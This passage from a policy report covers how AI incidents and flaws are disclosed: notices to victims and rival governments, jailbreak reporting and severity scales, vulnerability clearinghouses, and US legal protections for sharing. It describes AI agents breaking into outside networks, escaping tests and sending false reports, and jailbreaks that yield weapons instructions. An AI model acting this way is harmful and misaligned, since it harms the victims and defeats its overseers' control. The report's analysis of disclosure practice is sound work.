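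The order of the titles makes sense in most cases. The owner of a system should normally hear first, because the owner can change passwords and close the hole. A government can look for other victims. The public can usually wait until the owner has fixed the flaw, since criminals could use an early announcement to find it. But if an agent has found an unknown flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, the developer should tell the government at the same time as the first victim, because all of those organisations are in danger and the first victim has no way to warn them.

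The developers' behaviour in 2026 did not consistently match these practices. Anthropic did all three in October over its models' false forms. Google told the companies whose systems Gemini had entered, but did not tell the public until a newspaper asked. In the Medicare case, the victim was itself a government agency, but a single email did not cover both practices 8 and 9 because the officials responsible for national cyber defence were in a different agency.

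Victims have less support in this arrangement than developers do. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece for the technology site TechRadar, Parnes (2026) calls them "dangerously exposed". The complaint has some merit, because the practices mainly advise organisations that run agents rather than organisations those agents might break into. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with its intruder before any developer came forward.

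The practices include a measure that would help, in which the agencies tell developers to create "inbound reporting channels" for outsiders to report a control incident or send information about one. A supplier that found a strange login from a known developer's network could then report it to that developer. But victims often won't know which developer to contact, and Hugging Face would have had to contact every company that might own the agent. A government office that received reports from both victims and developers could match them, and CISA already does similar work for ordinary attacks.

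Victims also have an interest in the evidence that developers keep, because internal files or passwords that an agent copies may end up in the transcript of its run, on the developer's computers. The fifth practice is to retain evidence, and investigators will want the transcript intact, but the victim will want to know who can read it and may want the copied files deleted. A good first notice would therefore cover what the agent did, what data the developer now holds, and how it has restricted access. The victim could then replace exposed passwords at once and negotiate what happens to the other data.

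### Notices between governments

An AI agent can cross a border without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's model did in Australia. Allies' national cyber agencies can warn each other through contacts they already use, but a rival state could mistake the same event for a deliberate attack by the other country.

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up.

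In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to something similar for cyberattacks. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malware, and a direct telephone line would connect a senior White House cyber official with a counterpart at Russia's Security Council. Officials could also send questions about worrying incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had set up in the 1980s to exchange notices on matters such as missile launches.

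The best-known use of these links came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US election, when the Obama administration sent a warning through the nuclear centres about Russian interference in the vote. Stolen emails had already been appearing for months. The message arrived, but its effect is hard to judge.

In September 2015, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for problems with either country's response to the other's requests for help with cybercrime cases. Little is publicly known about whether anyone used it. Experience with other hotlines suggests that getting officials to answer is harder than installing the equipment. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

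In the 2016 warning, the injured country complained to the country it blamed. A useful notice about an AI agent would often have to go the other way, from the government of the agent's home country. American officials might have to tell Beijing that a US company's agent was inside a Chinese network, that nobody had ordered it there, and how to find it. It would be odd for a government to volunteer this to a rival. The notice would reveal what American models can do and perhaps which flaw the agent had used, and Chinese officials might suspect that the accident was a cover story for espionage.

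A notice is still worth sending because the victim cannot tell from its own logs whether a person ordered the attack, as Hugging Face found. Without a notice, a government that discovers a skilled intruder from a rival's territory in its power grid would probably assume the rival had attacked deliberately. A prompt notice with technical details that the victim could check would make it more believable that the intrusion was an accident, particularly if the sender had also shut the agent down. A few honest notices about minor cases would also help, because officials on both sides would have some practice in reading them before one about a dangerous case arrived.

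Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which incidents warrant a message. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a blog post on the forum LessWrong, proposes eight criteria to apply in sequence and describes testing them on real AI incidents. The post covers loss of control, cyber capabilities, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It argues that escalation has to come early enough for other countries to help contain the damage. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, so the two governments would need a way to send a provisional message and correct it later without the correction looking like deceit.

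It would also depend on what companies tell their own governments. American officials can't warn China about an agent they don't know about, and OpenAI took weeks to tell even a friendly country about the Medicare break-in. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry instead, the ministry's security staff might well have found it first.

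## Sharing vulnerabilities and threats among developers and defenders

Much of what security teams share is about dangers that have not yet caused harm, such as a flaw nobody has exploited or a gang preparing an attack. Companies usually find it easier to share these warnings than to report an incident, because there is no victim to notify and less risk of being sued. But the details that help a defender fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, so it matters a great deal who learns them first.

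### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about risks peculiar to the most advanced models. FMF lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
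- Threats are directed at gaining unauthorised access to a model or manipulating it. Members can share an attacker's methods, or the same sort of threat indicators that banks exchange.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in making biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

The last category has little precedent in ISACs, since banks rarely need to warn each other that their own products have become more dangerous.

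Suppose an FMF member finds that its model gives dangerous chemistry advice when the request looks like an exam paper. The member can share the prompts with other members in confidence, and their safety teams can try them on their own models. If the prompts work there too, the teams can generate many similar ones and train their models to refuse them. FMF lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all for safety or security, so a member could not use the prompts in an advertisement about a rival's weak safeguards. FMF also designed the exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

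In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and advice on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The report did not specify how many items members had shared, how quickly they had shared them, or how many of the six had contributed.

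Governments are not part of this exchange. In May FMF was still exploring what it could appropriately share with them. Meserole told a congressional subcommittee in June that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Officials can therefore hear from a company about its own models, but they aren't automatically told what the six companies have learned from each other.

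Meserole, who runs the Forum, also said that policymakers had known relatively little about where AI's hacking abilities were heading. But the trend was public. Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that models would score about 87% on a standard programming test a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. If officials were still surprised, they probably needed an explanation of the trend more than another confidential channel. Meserole does not want new channels either. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to share, and on when the public could obtain what companies give the government.

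The agreement would have helped only partly with the break-ins of 2026. An agent's ability to break into other systems is a capability of concern, but the Claude and Gemini break-ins also involved configuration errors in tests run or built by outside firms, which are not Forum members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other developers of frontier models. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced its own Shared AI Findings Exchange in August. If the two exchanges do not pass warnings to each other, a developer will have to join both to receive them all.

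### How coordinated disclosure works

People outside the company that makes a product find many of its flaws. If they publish at once, attackers can use the flaw before a fix exists. If they tell only the maker, the maker can ignore them. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that researchers and software companies reached after years of argument, and it usually has four steps:

1. The finder privately sends the maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the maker does not answer, or the flaw affects several makers, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has done this work since 1988.
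2. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. Citrix Bleed, for instance, is CVE-2023-4966. Analysts usually also rate its severity on a ten-point scale called CVSS.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix during an embargo, an agreed period of silence that often lasts a few months. The coordinator can tell other affected makers in confidence.
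4. The maker releases the fix, and the finder or the maker publishes an account of the flaw. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder may publish anyway.

The threat of publication gives the maker a reason to fix a flaw quickly. But attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit the flaw by studying the fix, so users who are slow to install it may be in more danger after its release than before.

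Government agencies support this practice. NSA lists joint guidance from July 2026 on setting up a disclosure programme, and CISA's JCDC checklist has entries for flaws as well as incidents.

### Why jailbreaks fit badly

Even the first step, reporting a flaw to the developer, can fail when the flaw is in an AI model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting ordinary security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

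The official programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even a resolved jailbreak outside the programme without consent, and OpenAI's cover every prompt and finding. These terms keep dangerous prompts off the internet, but they also remove the publication deadline that makes coordinated disclosure work, leaving researchers with no way to put pressure on a slow developer.

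They also make it hard to warn other developers. A flaw in PHP is specific to PHP, but a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and it is unclear whether a researcher bound by one company's agreement may tell the others. Longpre and Appel (2025) observed in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often told only one developer even before these programmes became contentious. They proposed a standard report form and a centre that would send each report to every developer affected. The Forum's agreement could do part of this job for its six members if the company that received the report chose to share it.

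Anthropic has since shown that a more open arrangement is possible. Its programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies what they find, and may publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

The company set up that programme after a dispute about a jailbreak's severity. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got around the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and the related Mythos model, and offered no details of the threat. The government then imposed export controls, and users lost access to Fable that night.

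Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was fairly simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is still unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Both companies belong to the Forum, whose agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks, but they had no agreed way to judge how dangerous this one was.

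The government lifted the controls at the end of June. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four questions:

| Axis | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of target or task does it work? |
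| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? |

The scores produce a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if no remedy is likely soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 regardless of its other scores.

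The score also depends on the date. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. A model that found it today would score zero, because every scanner already detects it. In June, the two sides disagreed about this kind of comparison, namely whether Fable could do things that other models could not. With the scale, they would have known what evidence to exchange, although they might still have disagreed about it.

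Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS, in November. But a severity score does not identify a specific flaw, as a CVE number does. Two researchers may submit differently worded prompts that exploit the same weakness, and there is no agreed way to decide whether they have found one flaw or two. This could happen often. Research cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in each of two leading models, all effective across many kinds of harmful request.

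Some jailbreaks may also have no acceptable fix. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped establish coordinated disclosure, to review Amazon's report, and Kahn reports that she concluded the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed". A model must be able to find faults in code to repair them, so blocking the technique would also take a useful tool away from defenders. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods use a few examples to block a whole class.

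When there is a fix, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user at once, which few software makers can do. The fix may not reach every user if the developer has released the model's weights, because people can keep using the old copy. Publishing a vulnerability also doesn't guarantee that the next version will be safer. FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave leads, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

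The usual disclosure deadline makes little sense for a jailbreak with no fix, because publishing the method would help people misuse the model without giving anyone else a fix to install. Researchers could still disclose that the jailbreak exists, which models it affects and how long the developers have known about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do roughly this. It would grade each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, and publish statistics on how long fixes take. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. It could become the start of such a clearinghouse, but only if developers respond to the reports it sends them.

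### Flaws that models find in other people's software

AI developers now also find flaws in products they did not make. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a small group of companies used Mythos to find vulnerabilities in widely used software, reportedly thousands of them according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The companies could then get them fixed before anyone reported them publicly. Someone who reports a single flaw can usually discuss it with the maker, but a company that finds thousands has to decide which to report first, and the software's maintainers have to deal with them all.

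In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for sharing vulnerabilities and threats, working with NSA and CISA and with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning so that participants do not interfere with each other, find and confirm flaws, and decide which fixes should come first and how to distribute them.

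The White House announced the resulting group in July. ICT Business' *US Launches AI Threat Coordination Group* reports that the group is called Gold Eagle and that the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Department of War and CISA worked on it with industry. The group brings leading AI developers together with companies that provide essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy suppliers. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said it included developers of open-source models but did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

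Suppose three developers' models scan the same file-compression library, which a few volunteers maintain and thousands of companies use. Without coordination, the volunteers might receive three reports of the same flaw and dozens of false reports. With a clearinghouse, the developers could divide up the code, and someone would test each finding before it reached the volunteers. Hospitals could hear that a fix was coming and arrange for staff to install it. The volunteers would still have to write or check the fix, though models can help with that too. The White House described a group of AI developers and service providers, but it is unclear whether the group would include volunteer projects like this library.

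A clearinghouse also collects flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so its files would be extremely valuable to a thief. Early warnings let banks and hospitals prepare, but every recipient adds to the risk of a leak.

### The PHP leak

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Researchers who had audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and the project released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). This was ordinary coordinated disclosure up to a point, but news of the flaws spread before the fixes were released.

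According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. They had few other options because there was no fix to install yet. Meanwhile, an attacker who heard roughly where the flaw was could use a model to search for it. Finding a flaw from a rumour used to take weeks of skilled work. If it now takes only hours, leaking a flaw's rough location does nearly as much damage as publishing the full details.

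By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) found no reports of mass attacks. The fears may have been exaggerated, or the precautions and the quick release may have worked. Either way, the case is a good argument for shorter embargoes and for telling fewer people during them. That conflicts with Gold Eagle's purpose of letting more defenders know early. Gold Eagle could reduce the conflict by sending most members only a date and a severity level, so they can have staff ready, and giving the technical details to the people writing the fix.

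### When a government hears first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers.

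Starting with a government made sense because an encryption algorithm has no single maker who can write a fix. Banks, browser companies and phone makers each have to replace it in their own products, which can take years, and publishing a full description during that time would help attackers. A government can check the finding, order its own networks to switch and warn its allies. On 2 December NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was genuine and concerned algorithms in current use.

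But governments also exploit flaws. The NSA defends American networks and gathers intelligence from foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used encryption could be useful to it until other countries fix it. American policy favours disclosure, and Anthropic quotes a US government statement that responsible disclosure of a new flaw is nearly always "clearly in the national interest". But the policy allows exceptions, and outsiders cannot check how officials decide individual cases.

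Keeping a software flaw secret can put the software's users at risk. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool that NSA had reportedly built for breaking into Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw when NSA did, its customers would have had much longer to install the fix.

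Anthropic and OpenAI limited this danger by announcing that the weaknesses existed. The US government can no longer keep the whole matter secret, and users can protect themselves by moving to the new standards even if they do not know which old algorithm is weak. PHP's users had no similar way to protect themselves before the fix came out. Both companies also moved up the date of their own switch to the first half of 2027, which gives others some idea of how urgent they think switching is.

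The partial announcement still left most people uncertain. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. According to Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* reported that the work did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin, however, relies on a different kind of signature. A bank in a country that Washington has not briefed may know less than a bank in London, although both might use the same software. Customers abroad may reasonably wonder whether an American developer's first duty is to them or to its own government.

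Notifying the government first has different risks when the flaw is in a product with a maker. Officials may act before the maker has a proper chance to respond, as Anthropic says happened with Fable. They might also delay a fix that the maker could have released in days. For most flaws, it would be better to tell the maker and the government at the same time, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest for jailbreaks. The duty to notify authorities under EU law is narrower and covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

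Giving a government a head start makes more sense for something like encryption, which has no single maker to notify, but the head start should have an end date. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently. Another developer, perhaps in a country with no reason to tell the US government, could find the same weaknesses without disclosing them.

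## Legal protection for those who share

When a company tells outsiders about an attack, it creates a record that a customer, regulator or rival might use against it. Congress tried to reduce that risk with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act suits the kind of report Boeing made in 2023, but it covers much less of what an AI developer would have to include in a report after its own agent broke into somebody's network. The Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

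### What the 2015 Act covers

Its protections apply to two kinds of material, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The Act borrows both terms from another section of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

- suspicious probing of a system
- a way of defeating a security control or exploiting a flaw
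- the flaw itself
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the channel through which an attacker controls malware
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, detects, prevents or reduces a threat or flaw. Congress excluded measures that break into or seriously harm other people's systems, so hacking an attacker does not count as one.

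Most of this protection depends on the definition of "cybersecurity threat". The term means an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its data. The definition doesn't mention a human attacker, so an AI agent's break-in can fit. But it excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, which matters for jailbreaks.

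The Act gives a company several protections if the material it shares qualifies and the company has removed personal details it knows are unrelated to the threat.

The best-known protection is against lawsuits. A court must dismiss a claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act allows. This protection covers only the act of sharing or receiving. If thieves steal a shop's customer records and the shop sends CISA the thieves' internet address, the customers can still sue the shop over the theft but not over the message. To be protected when sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process (email, a web form or an automated feed). The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator and for a regulated company's messages to its regulator about a threat.

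Competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators or helping each other deal with a threat. They still cannot use the exchange to fix prices or divide up customers.

Agencies must withhold indicators from anyone who files a public-records request, including a request under state or local law.

The limit on regulators is only partial. When a company gives an indicator to the federal government, no federal, state or local government may use it to regulate that company's "lawful activities", or steps it took under mandatory standards. This bar might not apply to unlawful activities. Regulators whose powers specifically concern cybersecurity may also use indicators to inform new rules.

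The government may also use indicators to prosecute some crimes, including offences under sections 1028 to 1030 of the criminal code. Section 1030 is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Congress presumably wanted the police to be able to catch the attackers that victims described. But if the reporting company's own agent did the hacking, the company is giving prosecutors evidence about itself.

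The Act covers sharing with companies, American governments at every level, and bodies such as ISACs, but it also excludes sharing with foreign powers. It therefore did not protect OpenAI when it emailed Services Australia or reported to the EU's AI Office. Even if it had, an Australian court would not have had to respect an American immunity.

### Three AI disclosures

The Act is easy to apply to an attacker's address. If a developer finds that someone has been using a server in another country to try to copy its model's weights, the server's address helps to identify a threat, so the developer can send it to CISA or to a competitor with every protection in the Act.

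Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because whether one counts as an indicator depends on what it is for. A prompt that makes a customer-service model hand over other customers' files is very probably an indicator, because it defeats a control that protects information. A prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent also defeats a safeguard, but it endangers no computer system or stored data, and the person who typed it may have violated only the terms of service. A lawyer could argue that a jailbreak damages the "integrity" of the model itself, but that argument would be risky to rely on in an antitrust case. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange both kinds of jailbreak, as well as information about dangerous capabilities, which fits the definition even less well. That exchange may be legal without the exemption, since antitrust law does not forbid competitors from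 discussing safety. The exemption would give the members certainty, which is presumably why Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance.

The third disclosure is an account of why a developer's own agent broke into another company. The Act treats its parts differently. The definition covers how the agent got out, which flaw it used and what it copied. It probably also covers a configuration error in the test, because a "security vulnerability" can be a fault in a procedure. The agent's instructions might qualify as an attribute of the threat. But a full account would also explain why a manager decided not to monitor the test, or what engineers had learned from an earlier escape. Those facts are often the most useful to other developers, but it would be difficult to call them "necessary" to describe a threat.

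| Disclosure | Threat indicator? | What the company still risks |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's address | Yes | A suit by customers over the attack itself |
| A jailbreak that exposes customers' files | Very probably | The same |
| A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions | Doubtful | Antitrust claims and records requests, as well as suits over any harm |
| How its own agent broke in, and what it took | Probably | A suit by the victim, and possibly use by prosecutors |
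| Why its staff let that happen | Mostly not | Use by plaintiffs and regulators |

A developer could split its report, as the company with the poisoned fraud model might do with Traffic Light Protocol labels. It would submit the technical part through CISA's form under the Act, and its lawyers would withhold the rest. Developers will probably do this if the law doesn't change. Other developers would then learn how an agent escaped, but not why people had given it the opportunity.

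### Lapses, short extensions and Senator Paul

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and Congress revived it that November when it restored funding. The protections lapsed again in January 2026, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (2026). Another extension ran to 30 September. On 2 September, a stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Six days later, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) was still telling clients that the protections would end on 30 September. It also warned members of Gold Eagle, the federal vulnerability-sharing group, that an expiry could "materially shift the risk calculus for disclosure".

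Almost no one in Congress opposes the Act itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills by Senator Gary Peters that would extend it through fiscal 2035. One of them would also cover the first lapse retroactively. A House committee voted unanimously for a similar extension, but the full House has not taken it up.

Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible, is the obstacle to a long renewal. He will support one only with an amendment that would make it illegal for the government to press social media companies to restrict speech. His concern dates from the Biden administration, when CISA tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters, who has accused no one else of blocking the bill, told Roll Call that Paul "continues to be the impediment". The amendment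 has little to do with a company sending CISA a malicious address, and Paul has leverage over the Act mainly because it keeps expiring.

In November, three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

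Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the Act first expired. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. This is some evidence that the industry groups exaggerate how much a longer lapse would matter, but the alliance's members were already committed to sharing, and everybody expected the gaps to be short. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force also stays protected after it expires. An AI developer deciding whether to join an exchange for the first time is more like the new organisations that Daniel thought might have been discouraged.

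Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal without changes, to give Congress time to update the definitions for AI. He thinks they arguably cover much of what is needed already, but he wants them to mention distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. These attacks may be hard to fit under the current definitions because the attacker may be a paying customer who never breaks into anything. A ten-year extension of the existing text would be better than a lapse, but it might remove the pressure to update the definitions.

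### The protection that went with CIPAC

The 2015 Act covers pieces of technical information. It gives little protection to meetings where companies and agencies discuss, say, how to word a reporting form. Those meetings come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which normally requires a group that gives the government collective advice to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its papers available. Companies do not want to describe the weak points of a power station under those conditions.

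The Homeland Security Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt an advisory committee from the 1972 law, and the department used that power when it set up CIPAC, the old partnership council, in 2006. CIPAC let companies and officials talk as a group in private and reach a common view. It never protected anyone from a suit over a breach, though people sometimes describe the exemption as liability protection. After the department abolished CIPAC in March 2025, a company could still meet an official on its own or send indicators under the 2015 Act, but it no longer had an exempt forum for group discussions.

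ANCHOR-CI, which replaces CIPAC, can restore private meetings, since its councils give group advice and the Secretary can exempt them under the same power. A company should check that its own council is exempt before discussing an incident that is not yet public, because CIPAC's status does not carry over to ANCHOR-CI. Even a full exemption would only keep the meeting private. If a developer admitted there to an agent's break-in, the victim could still sue.

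### The decision to report

A company's lawyers can set all this out as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an incident comes to light although the company keeps quiet, and *F* everything it would then lose, including the penalty for having hidden it. Let *C* be the cost of disclosing, and *H* the value of the help it gets in return. A company that cares only about its own costs reports when

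*p* × *F* > *C* − *H*

In the hypothetical case of the agent that copied a supplier's unpublished prices, suppose disclosure would cost the developer $10 million, half in regulatory penalties and half in lawsuits, legal fees and lost customers. CISA's help is worth $1 million, which reduces the net cost to $9 million. If the developer stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the supplier finds out on its own, which would cost the developer $30 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $6 million, less than the cost of disclosure, so the developer stays silent. It would report only if the chance of discovery were above 30%.

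If regulators promise not to penalise companies that report promptly, the cost of disclosure falls to $5 million, or $4 million after the help. Silence still costs $6 million on average, so the developer reports. Reporting is now worthwhile when the chance of discovery is above about 13%, down from 30%.

The result changes if regulators are also lenient with developers that don't report. Suppose $12 million of the $30 million is regulatory penalties, and agencies waive those too. Silence then costs 20% of $18 million, or $3.6 million, which is less than the $4 million for reporting, so the developer keeps quiet again. A safe harbour therefore has to protect only developers that report. An agency that enforces less against everyone may get no more reports than before.

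The expiry of the 2015 Act would have a similar effect. If losing its antitrust and public-records protections added $3 million to the cost of disclosure, the net cost after the safe harbour would be $7 million, and staying silent would again be cheaper.

Governments can also raise the expected cost of staying silent. If better logs, protected whistleblowers or a place for victims to report raised the chance of discovery to 35%, silence would cost the developer an expected $10.5 million, and it would report even without a safe harbour. The chance of discovery varied widely between incidents in 2026. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face break-in quiet for long, but the Philadelphia police would probably never have traced Claude's false tip.

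Anthropic reported the tip anyway, which suggests that the inequality omits some motives. The company may have wanted a reputation for candour, or its staff may have thought reporting was right. It also omits the benefit to everyone else. If a report costs one developer $9 million and saves ten others $2 million each, it is worth making, but the developer that makes it gets none of the $20 million. That is the best economic argument for some kind of legal help.

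### From threats to a safe harbour

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, relied on threats. Hoefer recounts that it demanded immediate disclosure after Anthropic had voluntarily told the government about the visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force as saying, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

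By 12 November the task force had changed its approach. At a closed meeting, its officials told agencies that their earlier standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage sharing. They urged limiting regulatory liability for 12 months, possibly longer, according to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). An administration spokesperson gave Reuters a somewhat different account, which EconoTimes relays. The spokesperson said members discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, and adopted no rule.

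Since 2015, cybersecurity law has tried to spare victims of attacks, such as a bank, from penalties. A developer whose AI agent attacked the bank is in an importantly different position, because it is asking for protection as the source of the attack.

In a memo on 7 December, the White House told regulators to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps that encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months, and the policy covers incidents that companies have no duty to disclose. Stan adds that companies remain responsible for fixing the flaws they report.

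So far this is an instruction to agencies and gives no company immunity. Its terms come from cybersecurity, so an agent's break-in should qualify, but stray visa applications may not. The White House also can't make promises on behalf of state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

That still leaves room for lawsuits over the incidents themselves. On 16 November, four days after the task force's meeting, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

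### Would a safe harbour excuse negligence?

Supporters of a safe harbour can point to OpenAI, which was sued less than three months after it published a long account of the Hugging Face attack in August. The suit may be justified, and Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI said anything. But lawyers at other developers now have a good reason to advise against publishing the same level of detail. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that current rules already do not reliably get incidents reported.

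The opposing view is that liability is one of the few things that make a developer careful before an incident. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), written for a California policy group, called safe harbours that limit ordinary liability for harm "a risky bet" under uncertainty. If a company knows that reporting promptly will remove its liability, it has less reason to check whether its test is connected to the internet. A court should decide questions such as whether a careful company would have stopped OpenAI's tests after the outage on 4 July, but with complete immunity nobody would be questioned about this under oath.

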